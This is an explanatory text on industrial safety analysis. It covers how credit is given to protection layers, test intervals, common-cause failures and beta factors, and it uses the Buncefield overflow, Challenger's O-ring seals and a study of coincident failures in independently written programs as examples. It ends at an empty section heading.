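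Some analysts made a cause look rare by splitting it into steps. For ethanol deliveries, one company multiplied 14 shipments a year by 0.001 for a ship carrying more than its documents stated, 0.001 for an outside inspector measuring the wrong amount, and 0.1 for the tank operator failing to notice. The result was 0.0000014 a year, or once in about 700,000 years. The reviewers doubted that the steps were independent. They also suspected that the company had counted the operator's monitoring twice, once in this calculation and again as a protection layer.

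Another company multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues advised removing both factors. Together they had reduced the calculated risk tenfold, so the company's final figure of 0.000048 a year should have been 0.00048, if everything else was right.

A third company took credit for equipment it did not have. It put the chance of missing an overflow at 0.019, based on the operator's rounds and two petrol vapour and liquid detectors that it might install. Until the detectors were in use, the company could claim no better than 0.75, about forty times higher. The same mistake is easy to make in an equivalence claim if the old measure goes out of service before the new one is ready.

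Many of the fifteen studies also failed to show that their layers were independent. Often two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or the same programmable controller. Under LOPA, two safeguards that share a part earn credit only once.

Suppose that two alarms each have a PFD of 0.1 and both take their reading from one sensor, which fails on 5% of demands. For each alarm to reach 0.1 in total, its remaining parts must fail on about 5.3% of the demands on which the sensor works. Both alarms fail if the sensor does, or if the sensor works and both sets of remaining parts fail:

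0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053) ≈ 0.053

Multiplying the two PFDs gives 0.01, about a fifth of the true figure. Counting the alarms as one layer gives 0.1, almost twice the true figure. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* likewise describes assuming independence as too optimistic and refusing any partial credit as pessimistic.

The pessimistic rule errs on the safe side in an ordinary risk assessment, but it can mislead in an equivalence claim. Removing the second alarm would raise the joint failure probability from 0.053 to 0.1, yet an operator could argue that the removal changes nothing because the alarm never earned any credit. An analyst comparing two stacks therefore has to estimate what the old measure contributed, including any contribution the safety case didn't credit.

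IEC 61511-1, the IEC standard for process plants, addresses a more dangerous kind of sharing, in which one device serves both the plant's ordinary control and its safety system. It forbids this where the device's failure would create a demand on the safety system, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose the level sensor used for control fails dangerously 0.02 times a year. If the safety system has its own sensor and a PFD of 0.01, failures of the control sensor cause 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 overflows a year. If the two systems share the sensor, its failure starts the overflow and also disables the protection, so there are 0.02 overflows a year, a hundred times as many.

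### Limits on what a company may claim

A plant's ordinary control system keeps levels, pressures and temperatures where they should be during normal operation. On a fuel tank, it includes the gauge, the alarms that use it, the valves and the people who operate them. Engineers do not usually design this system to the standards for safety equipment, so IEC 61511-1 limits the credit it can earn. Its risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD, must be below ten. To claim more, a company must design the system to the safety standard's requirements.

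This cap can decide an equivalence claim by itself. Suppose an operator wants to replace the high-level switch, which has a PFD of 0.01, with an automatic shutdown programmed into the ordinary control system. The supplier calculates a PFD of 0.005 for the shutdown, half that of the switch. Under the cap, however, the safety case can credit the shutdown only with a PFD slightly above 0.1, about ten times that of the switch, so the claim fails.

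Chambers and colleagues point out that a more detailed calculation does not lift the cap. One reason is that the calculation usually covers only part of the problem. Chambers and Pearson found that most of the studies they reviewed did not adequately consider software failures, human mistakes and weaknesses in the design and operation of the control system.

A matching limit applies when the control system causes the problem. An analyst may not assume that it has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.1 times a year. In one of the fifteen studies, the company calculated that its tank gauging system would fail 0.04 times a year, and the reviewers rejected the figure as too low.

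The limit of 10 failures per million hours applies to the complete control function. In an example from Chambers and Pearson, the sensor fails 3.5 times per million hours, the controller 1.5 times and the valve 5 times. Each rate is below the limit, but together they add up to exactly 10. An analyst who quoted only the sensor's rate would understate the function's failure rate by a factor of almost three.

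Under the Health and Safety Executive's guidance on fuel tanks, an analyst may credit the control system with at most two protective functions, for example an automatic control and an alarm, or with only one if a failure of the control system started the scenario. Functions that are credited separately need separate sensors and separate valves or pumps, because these parts typically fail most often. They may share the central controller only if a detailed analysis supports this. Some companies never credit more than one function from the same controller.

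Ed Marszal discusses the same two-item limit in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, where he also warns that a standby controller does not count as redundancy. In the example above, the gauge alarm already counts as one of the two items. The new shutdown would be the second, so the operator could not make up the shortfall by programming a third function into the same system.

Companies can combine separate systems to reach a higher safety integrity level (SIL). In an IEC example, a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system together meet a need for SIL 3. The company has to assess whether the two could fail together, including whether they are physically separate and use different technology. The assessment can also reveal less obvious links, such as a sticky product that plugs relief valves and may plug the sensors too.

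The standard's 2016 edition sets extra conditions where instruments alone have to reduce a risk 10,000-fold or more. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the company must first reconsider using a safer process or safeguards that do not use instruments, and look again at what could make all the instruments fail together. If it still wants to rely on instruments, it must calculate the effect of those shared causes. Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor where only the control and safety instruments protect against a runaway reaction that could release flammable gas.

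### Where a probability of failure on demand comes from

A high-level switch does nothing until a tank is too full, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test or demand. The switch's PFD therefore depends on how often it fails and how long each fault lasts.

Let λ be the number of dangerous failures a year and T the number of years between tests. Assume that failures are equally likely at any time and that each test finds and repairs every fault. At a time t after a test, the probability that the switch has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. It rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. Since a demand may come at any moment, the PFD is the average over the interval:

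PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The formula gives these results for a switch that fails 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. The last column uses the figures from the earlier tank example, with 0.1 misrouted deliveries a year and a PFD of 0.1 for the supervisor.

| Time between tests | Average PFD | PFD just before a test | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
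| 2 years | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 4 years | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |

A site that lets annual tests slip to every four years makes the switch four times as likely to fail on demand. If the operator installed it as the equivalent of a layer with a PFD of 0.01, the two are no longer equivalent. The equipment list would not reveal this, because the switch is still the same model with the same failure rate. The IEC requires designers to include the test interval in the specification of a safety system. An equivalence claim should also state the test interval as a condition.

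Two different devices can be equivalent under this formula. A more reliable switch that fails 0.005 times a year and is tested every four years also has a PFD of 0.005 × 4/2 = 0.01. A site where testing is difficult might reasonably prefer it.

Both assumptions about the test are optimistic. Many tests exercise only part of a device. Suppose that the yearly test finds 90% of the possible faults and that the others remain until the site replaces the switch after 20 years. The PFD becomes

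(0.9 × 0.02 × 1/2) + (0.1 × 0.02 × 20/2) = 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029

which is almost three times the simple estimate. More than two thirds of this comes from the faults that the test misses, so testing every month would hardly help.

A test can also leave the switch disabled. If that happens after one test in fifty, the switch is out of action 2% of the time, and the PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. Testing more often does not reduce this 2%, because each test is another chance to leave the switch disabled.

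Equipment that people use regularly may need no special test. The Health and Safety Executive considers a tank gauge that fails at random during the year, when the tank is filling for only part of the year. If the gauge fails 0.1 times a year and the tank is filling for 876 hours, a tenth of the year, the analyst may count 0.01 failures a year. This is correct only if staff reliably detect any earlier failure before they start the next delivery, for example by measuring the level independently, which serves as a test of the gauge. Without that check, a gauge that fails between deliveries is still broken when the next one starts, so all 0.1 failures count.

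When a test finds a dangerous fault in a layer that has no spare, the IEC lets the operator either put the process into a safe state or repair the fault within the time that the reliability calculation assumed. Until the repair is complete, temporary measures must reduce the risk at least as much as the system did before the fault. On the example tank, a person who measures the level by hand in place of the switch could therefore fail on no more than one demand in a hundred.

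The failure rate should come from similar equipment in similar conditions. If a site has used fifteen switches for ten years and its tests have found three dangerous failures, the rate is 3/150 = 0.02 per switch per year. Analysts often take figures from other sources instead. Chambers and Pearson found studies that applied a manufacturer's failure rate for a radar level device to a complete tank gauging system. They also warn that two databases with identical values may have copied the same source, in which case the second adds no support.

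### The protections on Tank 912

The 2005 overflow at Buncefield shows how little credit a well-equipped tank can earn. The tank had a gauge with alarms and a high-level switch, and the supervisors had an on-screen emergency stop button. The COMAH Competent Authority investigated and explained why each of these failed that night.

| Protection | Intended effect | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Level display | Supervisor notices the tank filling up | Gauge had stuck; other windows covered the tank's display |
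| Three gauge alarms | Supervisor acts at successive levels | Took their reading from the stuck gauge |
| Stop button on the screen | Closes the valves at the tanks | Never fitted into the system |
| High-level switch | Closes the pipeline valves and sounds an alarm | Test lever left the switch disabled |

In a scenario that starts with a sticking gauge, the display and the alarms earn no credit. The supervisors had few other ways to discover the problem. They could not see the flow rate in the pipeline filling Tank 912, so they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading did not match the filling data. That would have warned them of a reading that stayed still during a delivery, but the site had not upgraded.

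The gauge was also far less reliable than analysts commonly assume. Several of the fifteen fuel storage studies put the failure rate of a gauging system at about 0.1 a year without giving evidence. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times before the accident, a rate of about 50 a year. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They did not enter these faults in the defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often they happened, and a failure rate estimated from the log would have been far too low.

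The high-level switch was a separate device that staff tested periodically, using a lever with three positions. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. Lowering it was useful only on tanks where the switch guarded against a low level, and on a tank like 912 it disabled the switch. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or fall into it.

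The simple formula would have given this switch a low PFD because the tests were frequent. But a switch left disabled after a test has a PFD of 1 until somebody corrects the lever. The tests also raised the alarm without the tank's floating lid lifting the switch's weight, so they did not check that part of the mechanism. After the accident the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, which prevents the fault even if someone forgets the padlock.

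Some staff had noticed that the protections were weak. One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Others sometimes used an alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock did not depend on the gauge, so it may have reduced the risk a little, but it could not have earned credit. The Health and Safety Executive does not credit informal checks, because no procedure requires them and people can change or abandon them without review.

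Stopping the flow was also difficult. The depot's control room could not shut down the pipeline directly. Apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to stop it were to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. When somebody finally pressed the fire alarm button, it started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

### Comparing two measures cause by cause

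Even a correct PFD is an average over all the demands a layer faces. Two layers with the same PFD can fail on different demands, which can considerably change the risk of the stack.

Suppose that 90% of the demands on a plant's protection come from stuck valves and 10% from power losses. The old layer, A, fails on 5% of demands from either cause. The proposed replacement, B, fails on only 1% of stuck valves but on 41% of power losses. Its overall PFD is

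(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.41) = 0.05

which is the same as A's. The layer that stays in place, C, fails on 5% of stuck valves and on 50% of power losses. If the layers fail independently within each cause, the results are as follows.

| Cause | Share of demands | A fails | B fails | C fails | A and C both fail, share of all demands | B and C both fail, share of all demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
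| Stuck valve | 90% | 5% | 1% | 5% | 0.225% | 0.045% |
| Power loss | 10% | 5% | 41% | 50% | 0.25% | 2.05% |
| All demands | 100% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 0.475% | 2.095% |

Replacing A with B makes harm more than four times as frequent. With one demand a year, the average time between accidents falls from about 210 years to 48. The whole increase comes from power losses, when B is least reliable and C works no more than half the time. Joint failures from stuck valves become rarer.

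An analyst who multiplied the overall PFDs would miss this, because both pairs give 0.05 × 0.095 = 0.00475, or 0.475%. That result is correct for A, because A fails equally often whatever the cause. For B, the analyst has to add the covariance of the two failure probabilities, which measures how far they rise and fall together from one cause to another. The covariance here is 0.0162, which brings the total to 0.02095, the 2.095% in the table.

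B can be a better choice than A when the remaining layer is different. Suppose that layer had the opposite weakness and failed on 50% of stuck valves but only 5% of power losses. A and this layer would fail together on 2.275% of demands, and B and this layer on 0.655%. Replacing A with B would then reduce the risk by more than two thirds. A supplier who knows nothing about the other layers therefore cannot promise that B is equivalent to A.

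B's credit also depends on what causes the demands. With the original layer C, B matches A only if power losses make up no more than about 1.1% of demands. At that limit, the stack is no safer with B than with A, even though B fails on only about 1.4% of all demands and A fails on 5%. A plant with a very reliable electricity supply might meet this condition, but would need to check it again if the supply got worse.

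The cause-by-cause comparison also tells the engineers what to improve. To match A, B has to fail on no more than 8.6% of power losses, because then

(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.086 × 0.5) ≈ 0.00475

Making B even better at handling stuck valves would barely reduce the joint failure probability, which would fall only from 2.095% to 2.05% if B never failed on a stuck valve.

These calculations still assume that B and C fail independently during a power loss. That may not be true if, for example, both rely on the same backup battery. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent (2008)* describes such layers, which have separate parts but share electricity, compressed air or cooling water. If C failed during every power loss in which B failed, the two would fail together on 41% of power losses instead of 20.5%. They would then fail together on 4.145% of all demands, almost nine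 times as often as A and C do.

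## Correcting for causes of failure that layers share

If two layers depend on the same backup battery, the calculation should include the battery's failure as a separate event. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes between redundancy and diversity as ways of adding protection. Redundancy means having more items than the job needs, so that one can be out of action. Diversity means using items with different attributes for the same job, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. Two identical switches on one battery are redundant, but a flat battery disables both.

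### Finding the shared causes

An analyst can start by listing everything each layer needs in order to work, including the people who look after it. Anything on more than one list is a possible common cause. For a fuel tank with a gauge alarm and a high-level switch, the shared items might include the following.

| What the layers share | How it could disable both | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One supply feeds the alarm and the switch | Wiring diagrams, traced back to the source |
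| Location | One fire burns through both cables | Cable routes on site |
| Maintenance | One technician leaves both devices in test mode | Work records, with names and dates |
| Calibration | Staff set both instruments against the same faulty reference | Calibration certificates |
| Environment | Frost or a sticky product jams both floats | Operating conditions, including rare ones |
| Supplier | Both devices contain a part from the same bad batch | Part and batch numbers |

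Wiring diagrams show only some of the causes of failure that layers share. If the operator of Buncefield had installed the second high-level switch that a supervisor asked for, and had chosen the same model as the first, staff who did not know what the padlock was for could easily have left it off both switches.

Supporting services are easy to overlook because they often belong to another department. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), services that support a safety system count as part of it, unless the system could do its job without them.

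When the analyst can name a shared cause and estimate how often it occurs, the best method is to model it directly. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* does this with a fault tree, a diagram of how individual faults combine to produce an accident. The shared cause appears in the tree as its own event, so the analyst counts it only once.

Take the supervisor with a PFD of 0.1 and the switch with a PFD of 0.01. Suppose that both depend on a power supply that is dead on 0.2% of demands. When the power is on, the supervisor fails on 9.8% of demands and the switch on 0.8%. The joint failure probability is

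0.002 + (0.998 × 0.098 × 0.008) ≈ 0.0028

which is almost three times the 0.001 from simple multiplication. If the site gives the switch its own equally reliable supply, independent of the first, the joint failure probability falls to about 0.001. Neither layer's PFD has changed, so a comparison of data sheets would miss the improvement. It would also miss the loss of protection if an operator did the reverse and moved a replacement switch onto the alarm's supply.

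### The correlation between two failures

Direct modelling covers only the causes that somebody has thought of. A correlation can represent the combined effect of all shared causes, known and unknown.

Let A equal 1 on a demand when the first layer fails and 0 when it works, and let B do the same for the second layer. The average of A is the first layer's PFD, p₁, and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The average of A × B is the joint failure probability, because the product is 1 only when both fail. The covariance of A and B is therefore the joint failure probability minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives the correlation, ρ. Rearranged, this becomes

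joint failure probability = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula is exact, whatever causes the failures. With ρ = 0 the second term disappears and the multiplication rule is correct. If both layers have a PFD of 0.1 and the correlation is 0.3, the result is

(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.09) = 0.037

or 3.7%, compared with 1% from multiplication. Put another way, when the first layer has failed, the second fails 37% of the time. A safety case that credits it with a PFD of 0.1 claims almost four times too much.

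The same correlation does more damage when the layers are better.

| Correlation | Both layers have a PFD of 0.1 | Both layers have a PFD of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.0011 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.0031 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the weaker pair's joint failure probability but multiplies the stronger pair's by about eleven. Good layers seldom fail together by coincidence, so even a small shared weakness accounts for most of their joint failures.

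As in the tank example, the joint failure probability cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. When the PFDs differ, this also limits the correlation. For the supervisor and the switch, with PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01, the highest possible correlation is about 0.30. That would be a moderate correlation for two layers with equal PFDs, but for this pair it means that the supervisor fails practically every time the switch does. A correlation is therefore of little use in judging how much credit is left unless the two PFDs are given with it.

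Because of the same bound, an ordinary risk assessment can safely take a single credit for a group of dependent layers. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* suggests crediting either the layer with the highest PFD, to be conservative, or the one that receives the first demand. Either choice gives a figure at least as high as the true joint failure probability, if the chosen layer's PFD is correct.

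To measure the correlation ρ, an analyst needs a record of how both layers performed on the same demands. If each layer fails on 100 of 1,000 demands, and both fail on 37 of them, ρ is 0.3. This works for layers that people can test thousands of times, but a high-level switch may face only one real demand in ten years. When demands are this rare, an analyst can instead estimate failure rates for each cause separately, as in the previous section's example of stuck valves and power losses, where the covariance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

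### The beta factor

A channel is one of several units that can each carry out the same function. The beta-factor model divides a channel's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, while the rest affect one channel at a time and occur independently. If each of two channels has a PFD of p, both fail with a probability of roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

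With p = 0.01 and β = 5%, shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and coincidental failures contribute 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009. The joint failure probability is about 0.00059, almost six times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two PFDs. When PFDs are this small, β nearly equals the correlation between the layers' failures, which here is about 0.0495.

Adding channels can reduce only the coincidental part. The table compares several arrangements of the same equipment. In a two-out-of-three system, at least two channels must detect the danger before the system acts, so one faulty channel can't stop the plant unnecessarily.

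| Arrangement | Probability of failure if channels are independent | With β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, either is enough | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Three channels, any one is enough | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| Four channels, any one is enough | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |
| Three channels, two must work | 0.0003 | 0.00077 |

With β = 5%, adding a third channel removes only about 15% of the risk, compared with 99% if the channels failed independently. A fourth removes almost nothing, because shared causes keep the joint failure probability above βp however many identical channels are added. Reducing β from 5% to 1% while keeping two channels would lower that probability to about 0.0002, so separate cable routes may be a better purchase than another switch.

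The floor arises partly because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers in the UK, notes that the basic model applies to a simple pair and needs adjusting when there are more channels. A technician who miscalibrates two instruments may set the third correctly. If only half of the shared failures affected all three channels and the rest affected two, the three-channel system would fail with a probability of about 0.00025. The third channel would then be worth having, although it would reduce the risk by only slightly more than a factor of two.

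The timing of tests also affects the result. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), by the 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with the standard IEC 61508, develops general formulae for systems in which a given number of channels must work. The formulae allow for common-cause failures and for the distortion caused by testing all the channels at the same time.

The distortion occurs because hidden faults accumulate in both channels together. If staff test two of the earlier switches, which each fail 0.02 times a year, on the same day every year, the average probability that both have failed is (0.02)²/3 ≈ 0.00013, even with no common cause. Multiplying their average PFDs gives 0.0001. Testing the switches six months apart reduces the probability to about 0.00008, because one of them has always been tested within the past six months. Staggering the tests also makes it less likely that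 the same person makes the same mistake on both.

For an equivalence claim, β can matter more than the PFD. Suppose an operator has two switches of different makes, each with a PFD of 0.01, and β is 1%. The joint failure probability is about 0.0002. The operator replaces them with two copies of a newer model, each with a PFD of 0.005, but β rises to 10% because the copies share a design, a supplier and a maintenance procedure. The joint failure probability is now

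(0.1 × 0.005) + (0.9 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00052

Each new switch fails half as often as the one it replaced, yet the pair fails more than twice as often.

### Where values of β come from

Many designers get β from a checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508. They score the system on factors such as separation between channels, differences between them, design complexity, staff training and protection from the environment. A better score gives a lower β. In the 2010 edition, the basic values run from 0.5% to 5% for logic equipment such as controllers, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves.

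The checklist makes designers look for shared causes, but its scores depend on engineering judgement and describe the system as designed. A site may earn points for having different people maintain each channel, then later give all the work to one technician. The calculation would then need a new β, even though the equipment had not changed.

The other main source is operating experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects nuclear plants' reports of common-cause failures and publishes estimates of alpha factors for different kinds of component. Alpha factors are the shares of failure events that involve one component, two components and so on. They differ from β, which is a share of component failures, because an event that disables two components counts as two component failures.

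If records for a pair of pumps contain 97 events in which one pump failed and 3 in which both did, there were 97 + 6 = 103 pump failures. Six of them have a shared cause, so β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, is 6/103, or 5.8%. Using the fraction of events that are shared, 3%, as β would nearly halve the largest term in the calculation.

The estimate also rests on only three events. One more would raise β to about 7.6%, and the analyst may have to decide whether two faults found a month apart had the same cause, or whether a damaged part that still worked counts as a failure. An equivalence claim is therefore weak if it depends on whether β is 3% or 5%, and it is sensible to check whether the claim still holds at 10%.

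### The limit on claims for redundant systems

Because β is so uncertain, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also sets a general limit. Under its 2014 principles, revised in January 2020, an operator should not normally claim that common-cause failure will defeat a redundant system less often than once in 100,000 demands. In ONR's judgement, this is the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system.

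Complex or novel systems may need a more cautious figure, such as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR allows for a lower failure probability in exceptional circumstances, if an operator can make a strong case from improved data and analysis. Even a claim within the limit needs evidence. Two channels with PFDs of 0.001 would need a β of about 1%, at the low end of the checklist's range for sensors, to reach one in 100,000.

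The limit can reverse the outcome of an equivalence claim. Suppose a plant has two independent measures that work on different principles, each with a PFD of 0.001. Together they fail on one demand in a million. The operator proposes to replace them with a single system of four identical channels, each with a PFD of 0.01. Multiplying the four PFDs gives one failure in 100 million demands, which looks a hundred times better. Under the limit, the operator can claim no better than one in 100,000 for the new system, which is ten times worse than the original pair. With β = 5%, the calculated figure would be one in 2,000.

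Where common causes of failure prevent a system from being reliable enough, ONR expects the operator to provide at least two independent safety measures that are diverse and segregated. Segregation means keeping the measures apart, for example in different rooms. ONR's examples of diversity include different working principles, manufacturers and design teams. The operator can then multiply the two PFDs, but only after examining what the measures still have in common.

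A separate ONR principle, the single failure criterion, requires that no single random failure anywhere in the systems provided for a safety function should prevent that function. Four identical channels can meet this criterion and still share a design mistake, so meeting it is no evidence that the common-cause limit has been met.

ONR is rewriting these principles. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), states that the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's reliability, however many redundant parts it has. It states that redundancy cannot protect against errors in design, software, manufacturing or maintenance, or against large fires and floods. The draft principle on common-cause failure gives no numerical limit.

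The omission does not necessarily mean that ONR has abandoned the figure, because the new edition separates key expectations from detailed supporting guidance (ONR, 2026). According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September and ONR aims to publish the final version in December. Without a number, an inspector could judge each system on its merits, but an operator would find it harder to predict what the inspector will accept.

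### The second seal on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, with the second as a backup in case the first failed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced how NASA came to rely on this backup.

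The contractor, Thiokol, originally proposed two different kinds of seal, one between the curved walls of adjoining rocket segments and the other between flat surfaces. Thiokol thought this provided better redundancy than two seals of the same kind, because different manufacturing tolerances affected each seal and each behaved differently during assembly. But the design needed pins that ignition could push out, and putting both seals between the curved walls made the rocket much easier to assemble. With NASA's agreement, Thiokol made that change, which removed much of the difference between the seals.

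In 1977 engineers filled a rocket case with water under pressure to test its strength. They expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut around the O-rings, but it bent the joint open, an effect they called joint rotation. The same movement widened the gap at both seals. The Rogers Commission later put the increase at about 0.029 inches for the first seal and 0.017 for the second in the kind of joint that failed. The second seal had contributed to the bending, because one side of the joint had to be longer to fit it and so bent more easily.

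Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and a January 1979 memorandum warned that the second O-ring could completely lose contact with its sealing surface. Thiokol continued to question the measurements. The joint's official status changed as follows.

| Date | Status of the joint |
|---|---|
| 24 November 1980 | NASA classifies it as Criticality 1R, with "R" for redundant |
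| 17 December 1982 | Marshall changes the classification to Criticality 1 |
| 28 March 1983 | NASA headquarters approves a waiver so that the shuttle can fly without the required redundancy |
| July 1985 | Marshall imposes a launch constraint after damage to a second seal, and the booster's project manager then waives it for each flight |
| 23 January 1986 | The tracking system records the problem as closed, which managers later call an error |

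The Rogers Commission describes a Criticality 1 item as one with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. The 1980 entry included an "R" for redundancy, but it already noted that nobody could verify the second seal as a backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum expected pressure.

The new classification did not change how people reasoned. Several managers told the commission that they had still considered the joint redundant except when its parts fit together unusually badly. Documents at Thiokol and Marshall continued to list it as 1R. In February 1985, more than two years after NASA had officially withdrawn the second seal's credit, a senior review cited "redundancy" as one reason to accept the damage from a flight on which hot gas had got past first seals.

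Some evidence favoured the second seal. On a flight in April 1985, the first seal in a nozzle joint, at the rear of the motor, never sealed, but the second held despite some erosion. However, Thiokol expected the second seal to be more dependable there than in the field joints between the main segments, one of which failed on Challenger. A second seal could therefore deserve credit as a backup in one type of joint but not in the other.

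The credit that the second seal in a field joint deserved could also change within a fraction of a second. In August 1985 Thiokol estimated that the seal would work if needed during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. By 330 milliseconds, the joint would have opened so far that the seal had only a slight chance of working. A single probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the seal would not have shown this change.

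Even the tests introduced a shared weakness. To check the seals after assembly, staff pumped air between the two O-rings, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded both from the burning fuel. With test pressures of 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, only one field joint showed seal damage or leakage in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half of the missions showed such damage or leakage. NASA and Thiokol knew that the tests made holes, but kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a leaking seal at lower pressures.

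Cold weather affected both seals as well. An O-ring has to spring back quickly to follow a widening gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, the rubber kept contact at 100°F (38°C), lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C), and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F (10°C). Since both O-rings were made of the same rubber and sat in the same joint, a cold morning slowed both.

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only those past flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage, so they saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission compared all the flights and found three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. It listed the joint temperature for Challenger's last launch as 31°F (−1°C).

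## Different designs that fail on the same inputs

A backup with a different design can avoid a shared weakness like the cold-sensitive rubber in both of Challenger's O-rings. But two layers with no common part, supplier or design team can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for any designer to handle.

Suppose two pupils take the same ten-question test and each gets nine answers right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about one question in a hundred. But if nine of the questions are easy and one is very hard, both pupils probably miss the hard one, so they are both wrong on one question in ten even though neither copied from the other.

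Most of the evidence on this problem comes from software. Programs do not wear out, so their failures come from design mistakes, and researchers can run many programs on the same inputs to see which fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program, called a version, to the same specification. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a prominent advocate of the method, suggested that developers might get a highly reliable system by combining versions tested much less than usual.

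Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, produce 241 true-or-false results, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference books but not each other.

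After the students had tested their own work, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

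Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1%. But their failures coincided far more often than the predictions in the table, which are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 551 | About 126 |
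| Three or more | 704 | About 0.5 |
| Total | 1,255 | About 127 |

On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

To test independence formally, Knight and Leveson calculated the chance P that at least two programs fail on the same input. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). They added the chance that exactly one fails and subtracted the sum from 1 to get P. Over n inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is nP. With K for the number observed, the test statistic is

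z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the prediction. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. With K = 1,255 and n = 1,000,000, they obtained 100.51.

The results for individual pairs show how this can affect an equivalence claim. Suppose an operator keeps version 12, which failed on 427 inputs, as one layer. The operator wants to replace the other layer, version 8, with version 7, which failed less than a quarter as often.

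| Partner for version 12 | Inputs on which the partner failed | Inputs on which both failed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | 323 | 1 |
| Version 7 | 71 | 71 |

Version 12 failed every time version 7 did, so the replacement would make joint failures 71 times as frequent. The two versions came from universities about 3,000 miles apart.

### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0° or 180°, so a program can check that angle. More than one programmer forgot about 180°. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the rest of the code differed, but the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

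Two designs can fail on the same inputs because of different mistakes. In many of the coincident failures, Knight and Leveson found faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input exposed them. An assessor who compares two designs line by line and finds no common error has therefore not shown that they fail on different inputs.

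About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and tests may also catch random slips, such as a wrong variable name, more easily than shared misconceptions, which would leave a larger proportion of common faults.

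### The dispute over the experiment

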